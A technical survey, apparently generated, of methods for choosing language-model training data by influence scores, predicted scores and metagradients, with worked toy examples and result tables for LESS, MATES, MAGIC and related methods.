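| Model | MMLU | TyDi QA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5 / 50.2 / 51.6 | 52.7 / 56.2 / 54.0 | 38.9 / 41.5 / 43.2 |
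| Llama-2-13B | 53.4 / 54.0 / 54.5 | 53.0 / 54.6 / 54.3 | 47.0 / 50.6 / 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 / 61.8 / 60.4 | 56.9 / 60.3 / 57.7 | 54.5 / 56.0 / 53.0 |

LESS did better than random selection in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and better than training on the whole pool in five. Methods that chose examples by matching words or the model's internal representations did little better than random selection, or did worse. For a question in Bengali, these methods picked other Bengali texts, including one about detecting hate speech. LESS picked an English example that required the same kind of reasoning, finding an answer in a given passage.

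Without the warm-up, LESS did hardly better than random selection. With gradients from the original Llama-2-7B model, it averaged 46.2 over the three tests, compared with 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 for standard LESS. Part of the gap with standard LESS may come from the missing Adam correction, since the original model had no saved values of m and v. With one warm-up checkpoint instead of four, the average was 47.8.

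Computing the gradients took 48 hours on a single A100 GPU, and the results filled 17.7 gigabytes. Choosing data for a new target then took less than a minute. This would suit a developer who wants to select data for refunds today and for delivery problems next month.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses that matter for our developer. The score treats effects as additive, so two copies of a useful dialogue both rate highly even if training on the second adds nothing. Also, a lower loss on the target answers does not always improve the model's own answers, especially long ones.

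### Predicting the scores of unscored data

Computing a gradient for every candidate in a large pool is slow, and the scores go out of date as the model learns. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* that leading methods such as LESS still score the data once before training, because repeated scoring takes too much computation. It takes less computation to score a small sample and train a second, much smaller model to predict the remaining candidates' scores from their text.

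Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, used this approach to renew the scores during pretraining. They measured the effect of each sampled text directly:

score(x) = reference loss before − reference loss after one training step on x

MATES trained its main model on random text for the first 10,000 steps, because there were no useful influence scores yet. It then scored a sample of texts by how much training on each one lowered the model's loss on LAMBADA, and trained BERT-base, an older and smaller language model, to predict these scores from the text. BERT scored the whole pool, and the main model trained for 10,000 steps on a fifth of it, drawn at random with better chances for higher scores. MATES then measured new scores on the updated model, trained BERT further and selected again.

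The rankings changed considerably over time. Among 80,000 sampled texts, a Wikipedia passage about American football ranked second at step 20,000 and about 23,000th at step 30,000. A page advertising forklift training rose from roughly 6,000th at step 10,000 to second at step 40,000. These examples are hand-picked, but the overall figures also show a shift. When Yu and colleagues fitted BERT to one checkpoint and never updated it, its predictions correlated below 0.5 with the measured scores at every checkpoint they tested. With regular updates, the correlation reached about 0.7 by step 40,000.

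Final average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose modestly, from 44.5% with random text to 45.8% for a model with 410 million parameters, and from 46.4% to 47.5% for one with 1 billion. The larger model outperformed its equivalent trained on random text on all nine, although several of the differences were smaller than the standard error. It matched the final accuracy of random selection with 43% of the total computation, including the computation used for selection. Selection took 11.5% of the computation for the larger model and 21.7% for the smaller one. Most of this was used to run BERT over the pool, so selection's share falls as the main model grows.

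In *ALinFiK*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) also train BERT to predict influence, but they expect one early set of scores to hold throughout training. Each score is the plain product of the candidate and target gradients at an early checkpoint. They argue that an example's gradient keeps roughly the same direction during training, and that examples with larger gradients than the rest continue to have them. They want to help buyers and sellers of data agree on a price before training, when there is no final model to examine.

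Their evidence for a stable direction is weaker than it looks. They measured the similarity between gradients at neighbouring checkpoints, which approached 1 by step 50,000, but small turns can add up. If a gradient turned by 15 degrees between each checkpoint and the next, always in the same plane, the neighbouring similarities would all be 0.97, yet after six intervals the gradient would be at a right angle to its starting direction. The mathematical argument does not settle the matter either, because it drops higher-order terms that are small only if the gradient already changes little. The falling correlations in MATES are a more direct test of whether old scores still rank data correctly, and they suggest that our developer should not rely on an early ranking for long.

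Pan and colleagues tested their method on 52,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 5,000 that began with "Howdy!" and had science fiction answers. The target set was 100 more examples of this kind. They computed gradient scores for 5,000 random examples, trained BERT to predict the scores, and selected the 5,000 examples with the highest predictions. About 1,200 of these were "Howdy!" examples when the scores came from the untrained model, and about 3,000 were when the scores came from step 1,000. Random selection would have found about 440. The method detects relevant data early in training, but the relevance here was easy to recognise from the text, since a search for "Howdy!" would have found all 5,000 examples.

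The predictor can be far smaller than BERT. *Neural Networks for Learnable and Scalable Influence Estimation of Instruction Fine-Tuning Data* (Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) uses a network with only 204,900 parameters. A separate language model first converts the candidate and the target example into lists of 1,024 numbers that represent their meaning. The network takes both lists as input and predicts the influence of one example on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür computed true scores for 5% of the candidates paired with 5% of the target examples, which is 0.25% of all pairs, and used the network for the rest. This reduced scoring time by 77% to 99%, not counting the time to convert the texts.

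The network's mean squared error was 0.063 for pairs in which both examples were new to it, and 0.072 for the pairs it had trained on. So it did no worse on new examples, although these came from the same datasets as the old ones. The error is still not small, since it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, models fine-tuned on data chosen with the predicted scores did almost exactly as well as models fine-tuned on data chosen with the original ones. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür kept 30% of the pool, and selecting that much data probably doesn't require precise scores. A developer who wanted only the best 1% would need a more accurate ranking.

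Unlike a fitted datamodel, all these predictors can score dialogues written after they were trained. But they learn to imitate another method's scores, so they also reproduce its mistakes. For a new kind of data, such as dialogues in another language, a developer would have to compute some true scores to check whether the predictions were still accurate.

### Scoring with forward passes only

A forward pass runs an example through the model and gives its loss. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes a lot of memory because the computer has to keep the model's activations, the internal numbers from the forward pass. Two recent methods avoid the backward pass for candidate examples.

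*Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) uses a symmetry in TracIn's formula. The predicted fall in target loss after a step on a candidate is η ∇L(target) · ∇L(candidate), and swapping the target and the candidate doesn't change this product. So we can train once on the target set and measure how much the loss on each candidate falls, instead of training on every candidate and measuring the target loss.

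In the small model, a step of size 0.1 on the candidate, 6, lowered the target loss by 0.72. A step of the same size on the target, 4, moves θ from 2 to 2.2 and lowers the candidate's loss by 0.78, from 8 to 7.22. The formula predicts a drop of 0.8 in both cases.

In the full method, Jain and colleagues first train the model for one pass on a small random part of the pool. They then train a copy on the target set at a tenth of the learning rate and compare the two models' losses on every remaining candidate. They repeat this over several passes and average the results. For the final selection, they choose half the data by highest score and the other half at random, to keep the data varied.

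This replaces a separate gradient for each candidate with two loss measurements per pass, which ordinary training software can make. However, the result is less closely tied to the effect the developer wants to know. The swap is exact only for a single small step of plain gradient descent. With Adam it fails even then, because Adam transforms the gradient of whichever example it trains on. For longer training, Jain and colleagues prove that a variant of their method agrees with the effect of adding a candidate if training reaches a proper minimum or if the model behaves like a linear one. They acknowledge that the first condition is unrealistic for fine-tuning. Their experiments also used 1,024 target examples, whereas LESS needed between 9 and 285.

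It still worked well in practice. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in five combinations of target and pool, and their selections gave a lower test loss than LESS in four of them. In some cases the gain over random selection was as large as the gain from doubling the number of training examples. They measured only the loss, so it is unclear whether the models' answers improved as much.

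ZOIF, the method of He and colleagues, stays closer to the classical influence function. It scores each candidate by how the candidate's loss changes when the parameters shift in one direction. To find that direction, it first estimates the gradient on the target set without a backward pass, by shifting all the trainable parameters in 30 random directions, measuring the change in loss each time, and averaging the results. It then uses similar estimates to solve for the direction that the inverse Hessian would give.

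ZOIF saves memory mainly when solving for the direction, which took 13 gigabytes instead of 34 for Llama-2-7B. Scoring the candidates took 13 instead of 15. Total running time was almost unchanged at about 44 hours, because scoring 200,000 candidates takes most of the time with either method. ZOIF is less precise because it estimates a gradient with millions of entries from thirty random directions, and the paper's error bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Accounting for curvature brought no clear benefit. In a test on the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the version that solved for the full direction averaged 50.9, and a version that ignored curvature averaged 51.7.

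### Later tests of DsDM and LESS

Other researchers have since run DsDM and LESS as baselines for their own methods. DsDM's advantage nearly disappeared in the MATES experiments, where it beat random selection by 0.4 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger one. Yu and colleagues changed the original test by using LAMBADA as the only target, which Engstrom and colleagues had already found to be a poor choice for general ability. But MATES used the same target and gained more than a point, so the target cannot fully explain DsDM's small gain.

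LESS has a better record, at least in fine-tuning. The table compares it with random selection, using results from the original paper and three later ones.

| Source | Training | Random | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 5% of the pool, average of three tests | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Pretraining a 410M model, average of nine tests | 44.5 | 44.6 |
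| Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür | Fine-tuning an 8B Llama model on 30% of the pool, MMLU | 71.9 | 76.7 |
| He and colleagues | Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on 5% of the pool, average of three tests | 49.7 | 51.7 |

In pretraining, LESS used almost forty times as much computation as random selection and scored a tenth of a point higher. Jain and colleagues also found no gain over random selection when they trained a model to recognise people's names. In the fine-tuning tests, LESS clearly beat random selection, but newer methods did as well as LESS or better. In one test on MMLU, DELIFT, which compares pairs of examples using forward passes, scored 83.1 and LESS scored 76.7. Such results do not show whether the difference came from the scores or from the rule for picking examples. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) separates the two by using LESS's scores with other selection rules.

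An average score can also hide a loss on one benchmark behind a gain on another. In the Qwen3-0.6B test, LESS scored 78.5 on SQuAD, compared with 69.5 for random data, and this gain accounts for its entire lead in the average. On MMLU, LESS scored 43.2, compared with 45.3 for random data and 47.1 for the model before any fine-tuning.

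## Can the effect of each example be computed through the whole training run?

TracIn and LESS estimate how much a training step on a dialogue would immediately change the target loss. That step also changes the starting point of every later step, and later training can enlarge or undo the effect. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the later steps by differentiating through the whole training run. This gives the metagradient, which is the gradient of the trained model's performance with respect to a choice made before training. If the choice is how much weight to give each dialogue, the metagradient has one entry per dialogue, which is the rate at which the final target loss changes as that dialogue's weight increases.

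### Running the chain rule backwards

Let sₜ be the state of training after t steps. It consists of the model's parameters and anything the optimiser keeps, such as Adam's two running averages. Each update is a function of the current state and the example weights w:

sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, w)

Training is a chain of T such updates, followed by a measurement of the target loss. Let aₜ be the gradient of that final loss with respect to the state at step t. The chain rule gives each aₜ from the one after it, and the metagradient adds up the contributions that the weights make at every step:

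aₜ = aₜ₊₁ · ∂hₜ/∂sₜ

metagradient = Σₜ aₜ₊₁ · ∂hₜ/∂w

The calculation therefore starts at the trained model, where the gradient of the target loss is easy to compute, and works back to the first training step. One backward pass gives an entry for every example.

We can do this by hand for the small model, a single number θ with half the squared error as its loss. Suppose θ starts at 2, the target is 4, and training takes two steps with a step size of 0.5, first on the value 6 and then on the value 2. The first step moves θ to 4, and the second moves it back to 3. The final loss on the target is 0.5, and its gradient is −1.

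- **The 2:** Its weight changes the final θ at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 4) = −1. Multiplying by the target gradient gives an entry of 1, so more weight on the 2 would raise the target loss.
- **The 6:** Its weight changes θ at a rate of 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2, but the later step halves any change in θ. The entry is −1 × 0.5 × 2 = −1, so more weight on the 6 would lower the loss.

Rerunning training with a weight of 1.1 on the 6 lowers the loss by 0.095, close to the predicted 0.1. TracIn would attribute a drop of 4 in the loss to the step on the 6, because it uses the target gradient from before the step and does not account for anything that happens afterwards.

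### Recomputing states instead of storing them

The backward pass needs every state of the run, in reverse order. Standard software for automatic differentiation would also store the intermediate result of each operation, which takes terabytes even for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Even saving only the state after each step takes too much storage for a large model. With 2 billion parameters and Adam's two averages, one state takes about 24 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so a run of 1,000 steps would fill 24 terabytes. In 2015 Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams avoided storing every state by reconstructing each one from the one after it, but this method is sensitive to rounding errors and doesn't work for every optimiser.

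REPLAY, the algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues, saves a few states and recomputes the rest. It divides the run into k segments and stores the state at the start of each. When the backward pass reaches a segment, REPLAY trains again from the stored state, divides the segment into k shorter ones, and keeps dividing until it has k consecutive states in memory. It differentiates through those states, deletes them and moves to the preceding stretch. The recomputed states match the originals only if training is deterministic, so the data order and all other random choices must stay fixed.

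For T steps, REPLAY stores about k logₖ(T) states and runs the training 1 + logₖ(T) times. With k = 10 and 1,000 steps, it stores about 30 states instead of 1,000 and runs the training four times instead of once. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for data attribution, offers a variant whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but its storage grows with the square root of that number.

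The backward pass is also slower than normal training because each update already contains a gradient, and differentiating through a gradient takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. In practice, according to Ilyas and Engstrom, computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

### Adding examples with a weight of zero

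A dialogue that is missing from the training set never enters a batch, so an ordinary training run contains nothing to differentiate with respect to it. Engstrom and colleagues solve this by changing the loss at one chosen step, k (a different k from the one in REPLAY). At that step, training minimises

loss on the usual batch + Σᵢ zᵢ L(xᵢ, θ)

where the sum covers every example in the pool and every zᵢ is zero. The extra term leaves the trained model exactly as it was. However, the derivative with respect to zᵢ is generally not zero, and it gives the effect of adding a tiny amount of example i at step k. A negative value means that the addition would lower the final target loss.

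In the small model, we could score the value 10 without training on it by adding it with zero weight to the step on the 2. At that point θ is 4, so the final θ changes at a rate of 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3 with respect to the 10's weight. The 10's metagradient entry, which is its score, is therefore −3.

With plain gradient descent, this score is the same kind of product that TracIn uses, except that REPLAY has carried the target gradient back from the end of training to step k. The score still covers adding an example only at step k. Engstrom and colleagues use it to estimate the effect of adding a copy to the dataset, which would affect the model whenever that copy came up in training. They chose k late in the run, at step 2,800 of 3,125 in one experiment and 150 steps before the end in another.

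### Updating the dataset

The developer can now improve a dataset in the way that training improves a model. Let cᵢ be the number of copies of dialogue i in the training set, which may be zero. Metagradient descent starts with a random selection and repeats four steps:

1. Train a model on the current dataset.
2. Compute the metagradient g for every dialogue in the pool.
3. Choose a random fraction p of the dialogues. Add one copy of each chosen dialogue whose entry in g is negative and remove one copy of each whose entry is positive, unless it has none left.
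4. Return to the first step with the new dataset.

The update uses only the sign of g because the counts must stay whole numbers. A dialogue therefore gains one copy whether its predicted benefit is large or small.

Metagradient descent is better suited to overlapping examples than a single ranking because it retrains the model each round. It may in one round add two dialogues that teach the same thing, but the next round measures the value of further copies in a model that has already learned from both. Each round requires a new training run and a new metagradient.

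### Metasmooth training

When applied to a standard training routine, REPLAY often gives metagradients that are infinite or don't help in choosing data. Even a metagradient that is correct at the current weights can change completely after a tiny adjustment to them, so a step in the direction it indicates does not reliably lower the loss.

Engstrom and colleagues look for training routines in which the metagradient changes slowly, which they call metasmooth. They test a routine with only three training runs, one on the original data, one with the data shifted slightly in a random direction, and one with it shifted twice as far. They then check whether each parameter moved in the same direction during both halves of the shift, giving more importance to parameters that moved further. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

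Standard training routines for a small image classifier were not metasmooth. They became more metasmooth with wider layers, a scaled-down final output, and batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's values) placed before the nonlinear function instead of after it. The most metasmooth routines produced classifiers almost as accurate as the best ones.

The optimiser matters a great deal when computing metagradients for language models. Adam divides by the square root of its average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so a parameter with very small gradients can make the metagradient explode. Adding a small constant under the root prevents this, but the constant and the learning rate both need tuning. A developer using metagradients may therefore have to change how the assistant is trained, and the selected data will best suit that modified routine.

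### Selection results

Entrants in the DataComp-small competition all train the same model, CLIP, which matches images with captions. They choose only the training data, from a pool that originally contained 12.8 million image-caption pairs, though about a fifth had disappeared from the web by the time of the experiment. Averaged over 38 benchmarks, metagradient descent beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten randomly chosen data, and it took the lead after only a few rounds. For most of the benchmarks, Engstrom and colleagues could draw target examples from the same source as the test questions, so the result applies to developers who have good examples of the tasks that matter to them.

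They also repeated the setting of LESS with Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Training data | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 35.2 | 41.2 |
| Chosen by LESS | 35.2 | 41.8 |
| Chosen by metagradient descent | 36.7 | 42.5 |

The gains are small for such a demanding method. The BBH test has 920 questions, so a 1.5-point gain is about 14 more correct answers, some of which could be due to chance. The MMLU result is based on more than 18,000 questions, so chance affects it less.

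Overfitting probably limits the method's results here. The method adjusts 270,679 counts, one for each example in the pool, to lower the loss on only 23 target examples for BBH or 57 for MMLU, so it can find data that helps with those particular questions and little else. The loss on separate validation examples fell at first, but the gap between target and validation loss widened from round to round. Engstrom and colleagues reduced the problem by using only part of the target set in each round and using the validation examples to help choose the final dataset. Our developer could overfit in the same way when tuning 10,000 counts on fifty refund requests, and would have to set some of the fifty aside for validation.

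### Learning a rule instead of separate counts

One way to limit overfitting is to tune fewer numbers. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give each example a continuous weight and compute it from the example's content:

weight = log(1 + exp(ψ · features + ψ₀))

The features come from a frozen model that turns the example into a list of numbers. The metagradient adjusts ψ and ψ₀, which contain far fewer numbers than the pool has examples. The developer can also apply the rule to new dialogues without another backward pass through training. As with the BERT predictors in MATES, the rule could fail on dialogues unlike those it was fitted to.

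Driss and colleagues tested learned weights on reward models, which score responses by how much people would prefer them. They trained on 155,577 human preferences of mixed quality and used 6,796 preferences about science, mathematics and coding as the target. On separate examples of the target kind, the learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, 15% lower than equal weights. Selecting the best share of the data with TRAK gave 0.619. The comparison does not isolate the value of the metagradient, because TRAK's scores were used only to choose which examples to keep, while the learned weights could also change how much each kept example counted.

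To save computation, they divided training into segments, differentiated through one segment at a time and updated the weights after each. Ten or twenty segments worked, but segments of only about one step made the results much worse. Weights learned with a small model also helped in training substantially larger models.

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, arrive at a similar calculation from control theory, which studies how to steer a changing system towards a goal. The example weights are the controls and the model's parameters are the system. Instead of the final target loss, they minimise the sum of the target losses J at all steps, which rewards data that helps the model learn quickly. Their backward pass carries a vector λ:

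λₜ = λₜ₊₁ + ∇J(θₜ) − η∇²L(θₜ)λₜ₊₁

Here η is the learning rate and ∇²L is the curvature of the training loss. The equation is the chain rule from before, with ∇J(θₜ) added because the target loss at every step counts. An example scores highly if its gradient points in the direction of λ throughout the run.

The theory gives necessary but not sufficient conditions for the best example weights. Applied literally, the condition on the weights would put all the weight on the highest-scoring example, so Gu and colleagues start from equal weights and make a single small update. They do this with a small model on a sample of the data, over short stretches of training from several checkpoints, and then train another small model to predict the scores for the whole pool. A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned about twice as fast from the selected web text as from the usual cleaned text.

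The 2026 paper *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* uses metagradients to guide the generation of new training text that gives a model a chosen property. This method does not need a pool of existing examples to choose from.

### MAGIC: predicting the result of removing data

Ilyas and Engstrom use the same derivative to predict the results of training instead of to improve them. Their method, MAGIC, trains a model once with every weight at 1, computes the metagradient with REPLAY, and draws a straight line from there:

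f̂(w) = f(1) + metagradient · (w − 1)

where 1 stands for a list of ones. This is an influence function, but MAGIC obtains the slope from the actual training run. It therefore does not need the assumptions behind Koh and Liang's formula.

MAGIC's predictions are accurate for small changes to the training data. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the training data of an image classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses, which the earlier methods often got wrong by orders of magnitude.

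Quirke and colleagues confirmed the result with their own implementation. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on different subsets. MAGIC's rank correlation was 0.983. SOURCE, which approximates the backward pass from a few checkpoints, reached 0.387, and a modern influence function called EK-FAC reached 0.257. In another experiment, they removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC rated most helpful for a test of biological knowledge. Retraining without them raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. So the scores were also informative when tokens were removed deliberately, though this experiment did not check whether they predicted the size of the change.

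MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each measurement. The average loss on all fifty refund requests counts as one measurement, so our developer could score the dialogues with a single pass, but learning which dialogues matter for each request would take fifty. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces the number of passes. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can give the metagradient of any weighted combination of the fifty losses. The paper's two algorithms measure a few well-chosen combinations and estimate the fifty separate results from them. MAGE is designed to recover the influence scores themselves, and SPELL is designed to predict the outcomes of retraining.

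### Where cheaper calculations go wrong

Many researchers still approximate the backward pass to save computation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examine the errors this causes. They remove one example from one training step, repeat the remaining steps exactly, and compare the actual change in loss with the estimate. They sort the errors into three levels:

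- **Configuration:** the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one.
- **Algorithm:** the formula replaces a curved function with a straight line, or makes another approximation.
- **System:** rounding and small hardware differences change the result even when nothing else does.

System errors were small. The main configuration error came from applying formulas for plain gradient descent to models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. Under plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies an earlier change in the parameters by I − ηH, where H is the curvature at that step. In the small model, η is 0.5 and H is 1, so each step halves the change. With AdamW, removing an example also alters the optimizer's two running averages, which then affect later updates. Deng and colleagues' correction, AdamW-influence, tracks the parameters and both averages, which takes about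 three times the computation.

The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects for models trained with AdamW, at the highest and lowest learning rates in the main comparison.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
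| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every case. When Deng and colleagues trained the digit classifiers with plain gradient descent instead, the uncorrected formula performed much better, so the benefit comes from matching the formula to the optimiser used in training.

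Most of the remaining error is at the algorithm level, and it grows with the learning rate and the length of the run. A higher learning rate makes each step larger and so harder to approximate with a straight line, and the errors accumulate over later steps. Doubling the amount of text for GPT-2, and so the number of steps, reduced the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at the highest learning rate but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at the lowest. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula for predicting, without retraining, which examples have the least reliable estimates. Its rank correlation with the true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89.

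These correlations are much lower than MAGIC's, even though both methods use a linear approximation. Deng and colleagues did not analyse MAGIC, but two differences may explain much of the gap. MAGIC differentiates through the actual updates, whereas AdamW-influence estimates the curvature from gradients. MAGIC also requires a smooth training routine.

### How many steps to look ahead

If errors build up over a long run, it may be better to estimate each example's effect over a limited number of later steps. Deng and colleagues propose scoring each candidate by its predicted effect on the target loss K steps after the model trains on it. K = 0 gives the immediate effect, as in TracIn, and the largest possible K covers the rest of the run. A larger K accounts for more of how later training changes the example's effect, but it also accumulates more error.

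They applied this while training the small digit classifier, drawing 64 images at each step, scoring them and training on the 32 with the best scores. The best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. This fits the error analysis, since forecasts stay accurate for longer when the steps are smaller.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half of a pool of instructions, with questions in several languages as the target. Perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss, was 1.886 when looking two steps ahead, 1.957 when scoring the data once over a complete earlier run, and 2.152 with TracIn. The short lookahead may not fully explain the better result, because the method also scored each candidate on the current model. The comparison left out random selection, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods improved on it.

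Driss and colleagues found that very short segments do badly, which seems to favour looking further ahead. But they compute exact derivatives, so looking further ahead has fewer drawbacks for them than for a developer using an approximate method. Such a developer would do better to tune K together with the learning rate.

### What an exact derivative leaves out

Even an exact metagradient reliably predicts only the effects of small changes. In the small model, the entry for the value 10 was −3, and giving the 10 a weight of 0.1 lowers the target loss from 0.5 to 0.245. Giving it full weight moves θ to 6 and raises the loss to 2. MAGIC has the same weakness, and its accuracy declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. Choosing 2,000 dialogues from 10,000 means leaving out 80% of the pool, so a single metagradient computed on the full pool is a poor guide to the result.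 Metagradient descent works better because it changes the dataset gradually and computes a new derivative each time, but it may still end with a dataset that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would be better.

The derivative also applies to only one run, with one starting point and one order of examples. If our developer retrains the assistant with the dialogues in another order, some entries may change sign. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the predictions over several runs with different random choices. Calculating the derivative for one run takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so ten runs take thirty to fifty times as much.

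## Why do scores for single examples mislead about sets and about later training?

The 2,000 highest-scoring dialogues can be a poor choice even when every score is exact, because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their individual effects, and those effects may change as the model learns.

### When effects do not add up

In the small model fitted to 1, 2 and 3, with 4 as the target, the influence formula predicts that the target loss will fall by 2.67 for each copy of 6 we add. When we refit the model, the target loss is 0.5 with one copy, 0.08 with two and 0 with three. Further copies move the mean past the target, and with ten the loss is back up to 0.58. Adding up the scores for ten copies predicts a fall of 26.7, although the loss was only 2 before we added any.

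A real pool rarely contains ten identical dialogues, but the highest-ranked dialogues can be close to identical. Dialogues score higher when their gradients match the target's, and gradients that match the same target also resemble each other. If two dialogues each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the target gradient, their similarity to each other is at least 0.62.

Examples may also help only when added together. Adding a 20 alone to the small model raises the target loss to 3.125, and adding a −6 alone raises it to 8. Adding both gives a mean of 4 and a loss of 0. Ranking examples by influence would select the 20, which has an excellent score, and leave out the −6.

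### A correction for pairs

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the usual straight-line estimate of how the parameters move, but they take account of the curve in the target loss. For a set S added to N training examples, their estimate is

change in target loss ≈ −(1/N) ∇f · u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

Here f is the target loss and H_f is its curvature. Each example has a vector u, its gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian of the training loss, and u_S is the sum of these vectors over the set. The first term is the familiar sum of influence scores. The second breaks down into one contribution for every pair of examples a and b:

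κ(a, b) = u_aᵀ H_f u_b

A positive κ means the two examples affect the target loss in similar ways, so the second adds less than its score suggests, while a negative κ means they complement each other. In the small model, κ is 16 for two 6s and −144 for the 20 and the −6. The table compares both estimates with the results of refitting.

| Added to 1, 2 and 3 | True change in target loss | Sum of scores | With pairwise term |
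|---|---|---|---|
| One 6 | −1.5 | −2.67 | −1.78 |
| Two 6s | −1.92 | −5.33 | −1.78 |
| Three 6s | −2 | −8 | 0 |
| Ten 6s | −1.42 | −26.67 | +62.22 |
| The 20 | +1.125 | −12 | +6 |
| The −6 | +6 | +5.33 | +8.89 |
| The 20 and the −6 | −2 | −6.67 | −1.11 |

With the pairwise term, the second 6 adds no benefit and the 20 helps only when added with the −6. But the estimate for ten 6s is less accurate than the plain sum, because the method still counts every copy as moving the mean by 1.33, when each copy actually moves it less than the one before. The correction therefore suits additions that are small compared with the existing data.

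Heo and colleagues work out which pairs of examples are redundant for classifiers. Two similar examples with the same label mostly repeat each other, but a model can learn where the boundary between two labels lies from similar examples that have different labels. If this carries over to dialogues, our developer would gain more from two near-identical requests of which only one deserves a refund than from two that both deserve it.

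To test the estimates, Heo and colleagues removed groups of similar examples, usually 400 at a time, from the training data of small models and retrained. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the plain sum ranked the groups well in some and hardly better than chance in others. Adding the pairwise term gave the highest rank correlation in all six, raising it by as much as 0.67. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as the plain sum. An earlier correction by Basu, You and Feizi (2020), which refines the estimated parameter shift instead of the target loss, gave unstable results.

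### Earlier work on groups

Older evidence on sums of scores was more encouraging. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed 1,700 groups of training examples, one group at a time, from each of five datasets and retrained a simple linear classifier after each removal. The summed scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true effects, although the sums were often far too small.

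The small model shows why adding up the scores of single examples tends to underestimate the effect of removing them together. If the data are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 6, removing one 6 moves the mean from 3.6 to 3, a shift of 0.6. Adding the shifts for the two 6s gives 1.2, but removing both moves the mean to 2, a shift of 1.6. The sum is too small because each single shift is measured with the other 6 still in the data, keeping the mean high.

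Koh and colleagues' groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, which may have made them easier to rank than the equal-sized groups in each of Heo and colleagues' tests. The influence formula also suits linear classifiers better than neural networks. Koh and colleagues constructed counterexamples and warned that the high correlation need not hold in general. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) later proved that picking examples greedily by influence can fail to find the set whose removal has the largest effect. Examples within a set can amplify or cancel one another's effects.

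### What it takes to avoid redundant data

The most direct remedy is to choose one example, retrain, and score the rest again. In the small model, the new scores for each added 6 are −2.67, −0.75, −0.19 and 0, so we would stop after three copies. *Data Summarization via Bilevel Optimization* (2021) shows that its own one-at-a-time selection amounts to this procedure when the loss is strictly convex, but takes too much computation for models of practical size. Choosing 2,000 dialogues would require about 2,000 rounds of training. Metagradient descent needs fewer rounds because it changes many examples at once.

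A far simpler way to keep the data varied is to use randomness in the selection. Train on Validation picks half of its examples at random, and MATES samples examples with a higher probability for higher scores. But both methods also select some examples with mediocre scores.

Heo and colleagues use the pairwise term to build a set without retraining. At each step, they pick the best candidate, add its vector to a running total, and lower the scores of candidates that overlap with the total. On small image classifiers, small sets chosen by influence alone covered only a few of the ten classes and produced worse models than random sets. Sets chosen with the pairwise term had classes as varied as those in random sets, and models trained on them had the lowest loss at every set size tested.

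They then selected 5% of the LESS pool to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tests. The table gives the average score over five runs.

| Test | Random | Plain influence | LESS | With pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 41.8 | 52.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 30.9 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
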